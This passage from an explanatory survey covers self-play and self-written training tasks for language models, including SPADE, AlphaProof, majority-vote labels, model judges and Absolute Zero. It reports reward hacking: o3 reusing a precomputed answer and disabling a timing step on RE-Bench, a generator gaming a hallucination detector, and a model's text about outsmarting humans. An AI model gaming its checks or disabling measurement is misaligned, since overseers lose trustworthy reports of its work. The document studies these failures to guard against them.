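SPADE, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, uses one model as both the designer of environments and the agent that plays in them. The designer writes each environment as a small Python program with two functions. One starts a new attempt, and the other takes an action and returns what happens next, the reward, and whether the attempt is over. In a simple case, the agent has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word and gets feedback on each letter. In the tool-use version, the program contains a small database, some simulated tools, and three to five user requests that appear one at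 a time.

The interpreter runs this program exactly, so any mistakes are in what the designer wrote. Before training on an environment, the system checks that it starts and keeps running through a few trial actions. For tool use, it also checks that the success conditions don't crash at the start, and a language model looks for tasks that are impossible or already complete. The designer's instructions list typical faults. In one, the user asks for an appointment next week, but the program accepts only dates after an undisclosed threshold. In another, a request to restock an item counts as complete because the shelves were already full.

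The designer also writes a hint for each environment, which the agent sees in only some attempts. If the agent scores 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, the difference of 0.35 is evidence that the task is possible but not yet mastered. The designer's reward combines this difference with a bonus, which is largest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of attempts without the hint. To keep the environments varied, the system shows the designer a passage from a web page or textbook each time, along with earlier environments that the agent found hard.

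Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games and tested them on two mathematics competitions, science questions, programming problems and four kinds of logic puzzle. They compared SPADE with training on games that the same model had written in advance, and with training on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments.

| Starting model | Before training | Fixed games by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
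|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

*Average score over eight tests, in per cent.*

The puzzles account for about four fifths of the largest model's gain, and they resemble the training games more than the other tests do. The gains on the two mathematics competitions were 1.3 and 0.9 points. The 58.3 is also somewhat inflated because it comes from the saved version of the model that scored best on these same tests. Even so, SPADE did better than a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Those games brought the 30B model to 53.0. SPADE's advantage seems to come from adjusting the environments as the agent improves, though the GPT-5.5 games also lacked SPADE's memory of earlier environments.

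After training in tool-use environments, the 30B model's score rose from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-bench, which tests customer service. Liu and colleagues observe that the gains were largest on the tests that most resembled the training environments.

A run of the games version used about 2,400 environments. The agent played each one 80 times, 16 of them with the hint, or about 190,000 attempts of up to 25 turns each. People wrote the instructions and the checks but none of the environments.

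### A language model as the world

Some situations, such as a conversation with an annoyed customer, are hard to write as a program. Developers can instead ask a language model to simulate them. The model receives a description of the situation and everything the agent has done so far, and it writes what the customer says or what a tool would return. Every turn requires a call to the model, and no rules define a correct reply.

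Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, using a model to make up the responses of unimplemented tools. They report that open models trained on such data surpassed GPT-4o on τ²-bench. But a language model also plays the customers in τ²-bench, so the result is weaker evidence about real customers than about simulated ones. Changing the simulator can also change the test. Liu and colleagues note that one rival system used GPT-5.1 as the customer in two parts of τ²-bench and no simulated customer in the third, which makes its scores hard to compare with theirs.

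Researchers can check a simulated world by comparing its replies with recorded real ones, or by testing the trained agent in the real setting. MuZero's learned model was tested against the real game every time the program played, because its moves were always played under the true rules. An agent that trains only against a simulated customer gets no correction from real customers.

### How errors grow under training

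Some simulator errors only add noise. If a simulator wrongly rejects one good answer in ten at random, the agent learns more slowly but still learns the right thing. Errors the agent can exploit do more damage, because training rewards the behavior that triggers them.

Suppose an honest approach to a task succeeds 30% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits a bug always counts as a success. The agent starts by trying the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. In a simple model of training, each round changes how often the agent uses an approach in proportion to that approach's average reward.

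| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Recorded success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 8 | 99% | over 99% | 0.2% |

When an agent learns to exploit an error in its simulator, its recorded score keeps improving while it loses the skill it was meant to learn. Even a rare error is enough if the agent occasionally encounters it, and longer training gives it more chances to do so.

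METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 took such shortcuts in 39 of 128 attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in sandboxes. In one task, which asked for a faster program, the model's code returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the program accurately. A real user's computer would not have had that answer in memory, so the shortcut depended on how the sandbox worked. On a larger set of general software tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. Because these were tests and not training runs, they show that a trained model exploits such errors but not where it learned to do so.

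SPADE partly protects against agents exploiting bugs in its environments. It replaces the environments after every four rounds, which limits how long the agent can exploit any one bug, and it gives the designer little reward for an environment that the agent always wins. But a bug that the agent finds in half its attempts produces a 50% win rate, which is in the range where the designer's bonus is largest, so the designer is rewarded for such a bug as if it were a well-chosen challenge.

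Training in poor environments can also make a model worse. When Liu and colleagues stopped training the designer and removed its memory of earlier environments, the 30B model's average fell from 50.2 to 40.5, and its score on one type of puzzle fell from 23.0 to 7.6. They did not establish what the agent had learned in those games, so something other than exploited bugs may have caused the fall.

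AlphaGo Zero had a small problem of this kind. To save computing time, the program resigned training games it judged lost, which replaced the exact score with its own estimate. Silver and colleagues had it play 10% of the games to the end regardless, and used them to keep the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5%. Auditing a sample this way also works for code or proofs, where at least some attempts can be checked exactly, but a simulated customer has no true score to compare with.

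## Win signals and their substitutes

AlphaGo Zero could check whether its resignations were correct because the rules of Go determine a winner for every finished game. Few tasks people give language models have rules that settle the outcome this way. As substitutes for a win signal, developers have tried proof checkers, votes among the model's own answers, and a second model as judge.

### What a game result provides

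A game result is exact, since any two programs that follow the same scoring rule will compute the same winner. Scoring a game also takes almost no computation, so DeepMind could score millions of training games, along with the finished positions reached during search.

The scoring rule is fixed code outside the network, so a player can influence the result only by playing. Samuel gave his checkers program some of the same protection by fixing the term for piece advantage.

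The same rule also decides the winner at every level of skill, from random beginners to superhuman programs. But human grading depends on the grader's own skill, since an amateur can mark a beginner's moves but not a champion's.

### AlphaProof

Formal proof is the closest substitute for a game result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean.

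A Lean proof starts from a formal statement and proceeds by tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. In a proof that some prime is larger than *n*, for example, one tactic can introduce the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, and later tactics can show that it exceeds *n*. When nothing remains to be proved, a part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof.

AlphaProof's 3-billion-weight network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics and estimates a value. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic splits a problem into parts that all need proof, the value depends only on the longest part. Two parts that need three and seven more tactics have a value of −7, while two parts that need five each have a value of −5, although both splits take ten tactics in all. This rewards AlphaProof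 for splitting problems evenly.

The search resembles AlphaZero's, with changes to suit proofs. Lean allows an unlimited number of tactics, so the search samples some from the network, and more at the points it visits most. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. Because there is no opponent, it never has to commit to a move, and it keeps one tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

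AlphaProof has no opponent, so it isn't self-play in the strict sense and needs another source of varied and suitably hard tasks. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. A program called the matchmaker hands out these statements, favouring new ones and ones that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It allows a longer search after each failure.

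The matchmaker randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove a statement, which makes training robust to bad translations. If the language model drops a condition and turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof can disprove it and learn from the disproof as it would from a proof, because the win signal is still correct.

Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU running for one day). Lean already provided a proof checker, but translating problems into Lean to supply the training tasks took more compute, about 100,000 TPU-days.

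DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of competition problems that experts had written in Lean. The miniF2F set comes from high-school contests, formal-imo has 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the third set has 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
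| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best competing system in the paper, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 88.9% of miniF2F and 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. The miniF2F scores aren't strictly comparable, because DeepMind had corrected errors in that collection.

The extra training in the last two rows focuses on the problem being solved. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them with the same loop as before. Lean checks every proof, so the system can learn from problems that nobody has solved.

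At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini produced 500 guesses. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on each problem it solved, while human contestants get only hours. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

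Later systems have gone further with the same checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

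### What a proof checker leaves open

The result of a Lean proof check has all four properties of a game result, with small reservations about speed and tampering. Some tactics run slowly, so DeepMind rewrote the most common ones to run up to six times faster and set time limits. During the search, the system also used a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. A learner might have exploited this, so DeepMind ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it used only Lean's three accepted axioms.

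Lean cannot detect a badly translated theorem, and bad translations are common. DeepMind's translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems into Lean on the first try. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, it got a third of the IMO problems right. At the 2024 IMO, experts also failed on the first day to formalise one of the two combinatorics problems. The original miniF2F contained some statements that were false and others with contradictory conditions. Contradictory conditions are worse in a test because anything can be proved from them. For example, Lean will accept a proof that any number greater than 3 and less than 2 equals 100.

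When experts had already formalised a problem, DeepMind could check a machine translation exactly by having AlphaProof try to prove it equivalent to the expert's version. It kept the translations that passed for further training. Translations of new problems can't be checked this way because there is no expert version to compare with.

A checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. In one *CompassPlay* (2026) experiment, a proposer wrote new theorems based on a solved one in its prompt. The proposer's reward was higher when training on the new theorem would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old one. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, often with only the names changed. All of them had proofs that Lean accepted.

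### Majority votes and pseudo-labels

When no checker exists, a developer can sample many answers to a problem and treat the most common one as correct. This pseudo-label adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning already samples many answers to each problem. It can be a good guess, since wrong answers often differ from one another while right answers agree.

Majority voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, with the other 10% scattered among other answers. A vote among 32 samples picks the right answer only about 27% of the time. This falls to about 12% with 128 samples and below 1% with 512, because adding samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

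Training on the vote then strengthens the preference. In one version of the reward, each answer earns the share of samples that agree with it. Under the simple training model from the shortcut example, an answer's frequency changes in proportion to its average reward, and the current example develops as follows.

| Rounds of training | Right answer | Popular wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
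| 0 | 40% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 29% | 71% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 14% | 86% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3% | 97% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 |

Each round squares the ratio between the two answers, so a lead of 5 to 4 becomes 25 to 16, and then 625 to 256. If the right answer had started with 50% and the wrong one with 40%, the same arithmetic would have made the right answer almost certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on rewards based on a majority label similarly drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

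This suggests that training on majority votes can help, but only up to a limit. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time on average, and its most common answer is right on seven problems in ten. Training on votes could raise its overall accuracy towards 70%, but no further. However, this calculation treats each problem separately, while a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one problem can change its answers to others.

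Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested what happens when a model uses the same weights for every problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by having it attempt each problem 32 times and rewarding attempts that matched the majority answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

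At its best, training on votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy. It matched training on true answers with two of the three training sets. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace at first, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The peak was about 75% of that model's final accuracy. Accuracy also eventually declined when training made more than two passes through one of the easier sets.

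The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Giving the same answer to every question always wins the vote, so it earns the maximum reward. They recommend stopping training before accuracy declines, but finding the right moment requires a small set of problems with known correct answers.

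*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of a science question that asks how much sucrose makes a solution of a given strength in 100 grams of water. After 846 training steps, the model calculated the correct 68.4 grams in its working but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the top speed of a wheel, just after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. The model could still do the calculation, but training no longer rewarded it for reporting the result.

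*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether votes can stand in for a verifier depends on whether the errors in a batch of problems have something in common. On this account, a wrong label of 12 on one problem and 7/3 on another push the weights in unrelated directions, so much of the effect cancels. If every wrong label is 0, their effects add up. This would explain why votes can work for hundreds of steps despite many wrong labels, then fail quickly once the model finds an answer that wins every vote.

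Some fixes make it harder for an answer to win the vote through agreement alone. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses answers to reworded versions of the same question, and its votes stayed accurate in training runs where the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. Another method, TTRL-Guard, is designed to detect problems where the correct answer is disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

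### R-Zero

Shafayat and colleagues used human-written problems. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used votes inside a self-play loop in which a model also writes the problems. Two copies of one base model, a challenger and a solver, take turns training. The challenger writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one several times, and the majority answer becomes the label for training the solver. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver's answers are evenly split.

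This reward keeps the questions challenging, but it also selects those on which votes are least reliable. If nine samples in ten agree on a label, it is probably right, but if only five do, it may well be wrong. VentureBeat reports that label accuracy, as judged by a stronger language model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a game, a harder opponent doesn't make it harder to tell who won.

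The models still improved, even though more than a third of the labels in the last round were wrong. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning and OctoThinker-3B had gained 3.65. The abstract of *R-Zero* highlights gains for Qwen3-4B-Base of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The models may have improved despite the errors partly because they were base models, which also made the largest gains from text games.

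Three rounds are too few to show whether the loop is stable. The reported decline in label accuracy suggests that it may not be, and one of R-Zero's creators told VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for the approach. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a follow-up, R-Few, which puts human-written examples into the challenger's prompt and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

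### A model as the judge

Voting works only for short answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays, advice and most other writing. For that kind of writing, a developer can ask a language model to grade each answer.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and others, mostly at Meta, was an early attempt to train a model on its own grades. The model, based on Llama 2, wrote several answers to each instruction, graded them out of five, and was trained to prefer the best to the worst. Over three rounds, its score rose on a test in which GPT-4 compared its answers with another model's. Its answers also grew longer with each round, so some of the gain may have come from a judge's bias toward longer answers.

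A judge of this kind is inexact and not independent of the writer it grades. A writer can earn a high grade with an answer that only looks good to the judge. If the judge changes along with the writer, the same grade can also represent different levels of quality in different rounds.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, faced this problem in a task without a ready-made verifier. They wanted to train a detector to spot hallucinations, meaning claims that a given document contradicts or doesn't support. A second copy of the model, the generator, writes such claims, and the two train in turn. The detector reads each claim ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of readings in which the detector misses the hallucination. If the detector misses it all ten times, the generator gets no reward, because the hallucination may be impossible to detect.

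The generator found an easier way to score by writing true statements. The detector rightly left these unflagged in most readings, but the system counted each such reading as a miss, so a true statement flagged in two of ten readings earned 0.8. These statements also harmed the detector, because the system labelled everything from the generator as a hallucination.

Yang and colleagues added two gates. A claim earns a reward only if it leaves out the known correct answer to a question about the document, or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began producing refusals and empty replies, which pass the first gate because they contain no correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for them. Without the gates, the generator earned nearly the maximum reward, but none of the ten claims the researchers checked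 by hand was a real hallucination. With all the safeguards, nine of ten were. Ten is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

With the gates in place, a detector built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved over three rounds on RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels. It was scored from 0 to 100 on both the share of hallucinations it caught and the share of its alarms that were right. Its score rose from 67.4 to 72.9, then 73.8, then 74.3, while GPT-4o scored 74.5. A simpler detector that learned directly from RAGTruth's human labels, without written reasoning, scored 78.9, and one round of self-play raised it to 80.5, so self-play added to what human labels taught but did not replace them.

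Updating the opponent also helped. On another benchmark, a detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4 over two rounds of training against an improving generator. With the same amount of training against a frozen generator, it reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6.

Yang and colleagues' claim that the method works "without external supervision" is only partly true, because the detector's first training used human labels and the main gate uses the correct answers from an existing set of questions. The judge worked as a win signal because outside facts limited what it could reward.

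### Errors that training survives

A win signal doesn't have to be perfect. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a paper by Pu, Weng and colleagues on why self-play collapses, cites two results that support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that training with a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time achieved most of the gain from a perfect one. Rad and others proved that the effect of training depends on how much more often the verifier accepts right answers than wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, right answers still get more reward on average and the model can learn. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes the model worse.

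Both results assume a fixed set of problems. In self-play, the proposer changes the problems the solver trains on, so errors can also enter through the problems. To separate the two kinds of error, Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop like that of Absolute Zero, a self-play system for code. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output.

Depending on the run, the solver's reward came from either the true output or agreement among 16 samples. The proposer earned more for tasks that the solver failed, judged by either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Some runs also had a gate that admitted a task to training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The experiment was repeated in a made-up language with 15 operators, where every valid program gives exactly one whole number.

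| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
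| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding the true output. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, even those that used the true output. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output can vary between runs. For example, Python may print the items of a set in a different order each time, so a correct prediction can go unrewarded. The tiny language has no such programs, and solvers trained on true outputs in it stayed near their starting level. Solvers trained on agreement still got worse, so such programs can't be the only cause of collapse.

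Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more for stability than the reward does. Their experiments support this for code, but the gate runs the program, so it already has the true output that the agreement reward ignores. The finding would be most useful in a field where a program can tell whether a question is well posed but not whether an answer is right, and their experiments don't include such a field.

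They also report that, paradoxically, with the gate off and the solver trained on agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. They think this proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's samples agree more easily. In the tiny language, however, the run with that proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%, so the effect may not be general.

In a further test, the gate leaked a set fraction of the programs that had failed its check. The solver trained on agreement, and the proposer on its own claims. Accuracy in Python was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% with a 5% leak and 65.1% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak. A threshold like Rad's would not predict this collapse, because a gate that lets in all the good tasks and 40% of the bad ones is still far better than chance. The comparison is loose, since Rad's result concerns errors in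 marking answers. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% for a run that stayed strict. The same leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

The collapse was also easy to miss. At a 40% leak, the model could no longer predict the output of Python programs, but its average over a broader mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% it had scored before training. The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy was a much earlier warning sign, widening from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak of only 5%. Computing that gap requires the true outputs, which aren't available in a field without a verifier.

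## Models that set their own problems

In Go, every move by the opponent creates a new problem for the learner. A language model that practises mathematics or programming has no such opponent, so in proposer–solver training the model writes problems as well as attempting them.

### From Alice and Bob to language models

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues described an early version of this idea in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). Two copies of an agent, Alice and Bob, share a simulated world such as a maze. Alice acts for a while, and Bob then has to undo what she did or, in a world that can be reset, repeat it. Bob is rewarded for finishing quickly, and Alice is rewarded for how much longer he takes than she did. If she needs 10 steps and he needs 25, her reward is proportional to 15. She does best by choosing tasks that are easy for her but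 still hard for Bob, which keeps them just beyond his ability. She can't set a task that is impossible, because she has to act it out first.

A language model has no such safeguard. It can write a question that has no answer, or one that it answers wrongly. A proposer therefore needs an outside source of correct answers, such as a program interpreter or a proof checker. Most systems replace Bob's extra time with *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

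Some methods, including Language Self-Play (Kuba and colleagues, 2025) and PasoDoble (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reward the proposer for tasks on which the solver fails. This rule alone would give impossible tasks the highest reward, so it works only if something else rules them out. A common alternative is to reward tasks that the solver solves only some of the time.

### Why problems of middling difficulty teach most

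Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, set the proposer's reward at 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the solver makes 8 attempts, the reward is 1 for 4 successes, 0.25 for 1 success, and 0 for 8 successes or none.

The shape of this reward follows from how the solver learns. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same problem, so an attempt affects the weights only if its result differs from that average. In the table, each attempt's score is its result (1 or 0) minus the average, and the second-to-last column gives the sum of the eight scores' absolute values.

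| Solved, of 8 | Score of each success | Score of each failure | Total effect | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

The solver learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, and a problem it solves half the time has the largest effect on training. Evenly matched games are the most informative for the same reason. GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which raises the effect of a problem solved once in eight attempts to about two thirds of the maximum, but the peak stays at one half.

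The calculation measures how much training on a problem changes the solver's weights, but not whether the change is useful. Most proposer failures come from this limitation.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model entirely on problems that it wrote for itself. Each problem is built from a Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 4.

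| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the list 1, 2, 4 | The output, 6 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 6 | Any list that gives 6 |
| Induction | Several lists with their outputs, and a short description | A program that does the same |

The Python interpreter sets the correct answers and marks the attempts. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs them to get the output. It rejects a program that crashes, uses a software package listed as risky, or gives different outputs on two runs. Pu and colleagues later found that training of this kind collapsed without such a check. For abduction, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output. For induction, it tests the solver's program on examples the solver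 has not seen, so a program that only memorises the visible examples fails.

Zhao and colleagues supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged. After that, the proposer saw a few of its own earlier problems each time, with an instruction to write something different.

The proposer's reward was 1 − *s*, except that problems with no successes or no failures earned nothing. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, though the formula gives the highest reward to problems solved only once. Both can be true because a very hard problem usually gets no successes and so earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *p* and it makes eight attempts, the proposer earns (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8 on average, which is highest when *p* is about 26%. This reward therefore favours harder problems than Yoshiyama and colleagues' reward does, but not nearly impossible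 ones.

The comparison covered three coding tests and six mathematics tests. The other models, including Open-Reasoner-Zero (57,000 mathematics problems) and AceCoder (22,000 programming problems), had trained on problems collected by people. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
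| Its standard instruction-tuned version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| After Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| After Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| After Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| After AceCoder (rule-based version) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points (50.4 to 48.6). But their model started from the coding model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain one. When Absolute Zero also started from the plain model, it finished 1.8 points behind. The fairer conclusion is that problems the model wrote itself were about as useful for training as tens of thousands of problems collected by people, which is still remarkable. After Absolute Zero training, the plain model also scored level with its ordinary instruction-tuned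 version. As with the text games in *SPIRAL*, some of the gain probably came from learning to use abilities the model already had from pretraining.

The improvement in mathematics is more convincing. The coding model gained 15.2 points without training on any mathematics problems, while models trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of 0.65. Overall improvement also grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human-made mathematics problems.

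Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and asked the current model for new problems, the plain model still reached 45.4. They suspect that proposing and solving interfere with each other when one set of weights has to learn both. Keeping all three task types added more, since deduction alone reached 43.3.

During training, the Llama version sometimes produced disturbing reasoning. In one passage, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that self-play still needs human oversight even when it needs no human problems. The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired such an aim, because its pretraining data included a lot of fiction about scheming machines and the reward did not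 favor outsmarting people. However, the reward did not discourage such text either, because the interpreter checks only the answer.

### Practising for one hard problem

Absolute Zero aims at general improvement. Yoshiyama and colleagues use the same kind of loop to prepare a model for one programming problem whose answers it can't check. The interpreter can still check answers to the practice problems, because the proposer writes a solution to each.

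They froze the weights of Qwen3-8B and added two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one for the proposer and one for the solver. When a single adapter did both jobs, it had received conflicting updates, which fits the interference that Zhao and colleagues suspected.

In one target problem, the solver must find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers from the list that includes it. With the list 4, 6, 9 and *K* = 2, the answers are 2, 3 and 3. The proposer broke this into steps. One practice problem was to find the largest number that divides at least *K* entries. Another was to count how many entries each divisor divides. A third was to find each entry's largest divisor shared by enough entries, which nearly solves the target.

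The proposer writes a draft problem and a solution program, then rewrites the problem statement and test inputs to match what the program does. The interpreter runs the program to get the correct outputs. A filter removes problems whose programs crash, take too long or always give the same output. In each round the solver makes eight attempts at each of 16 new problems and 32 old ones that it solved between 10% and 80% of the time when it last tried them. Fifty rounds add up to about 19,000 attempts for a single target, though most of the improvement came in the first ten.

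The targets came from LiveCodeBench v6, 131 programming problems that appeared after Qwen3-8B's training data ended. Yoshiyama and colleagues kept the 28 that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Its average on these was 27%. They scored each method by the share of its eight final submissions that were correct. With no way to check answers to the target, the score rose by 35 percentage points, though they do not name the baseline for this figure in their abstract. At every strength of checker they tried, the method also beat plain sampling, voting among programs by their behaviour, and a method that rewrites the model's own notes.

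Voting did slightly better than self-play on problems where the correct solution was the model's most common one. Voting did much worse when the correct solution ranked second, and couldn't find it when it ranked third or lower. Self-play's performance declined more gradually. Self-play can help in these cases because the solver learns from practice problems with known answers and never from its own votes on the target problem.

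The method's gain was about zero on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With a strong checker, it did slightly worse on these problems than sampling from the original model and keeping whatever passed. The experiment also left out every problem that the model never solved in 512 attempts. It is therefore evidence that self-play can make occasional successes reliable, but not that self-play can produce solutions the model almost never finds.

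### Different stories, same problem

A proposer can earn a reward for difficulty while repeatedly writing the same few problems. Asking it for variety helps. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, and the mathematics average fell by more than five points.

But variety can be superficial. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines loops such as R-Zero, where early gains often fade as training goes on, and attributes this to a "diversity illusion". If a system compares problems only within the current batch, each batch looks varied, but topics disappear and return over successive rounds, much as the naive learner in rock-paper-scissors keeps coming back to rock. Problems may also differ only in their wording. A problem about a train that covers 120 kilometres in two hours and one about a pump that moves 120 litres in two hours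 look unrelated to a program that compares words, but both are solved by dividing 120 by 2.

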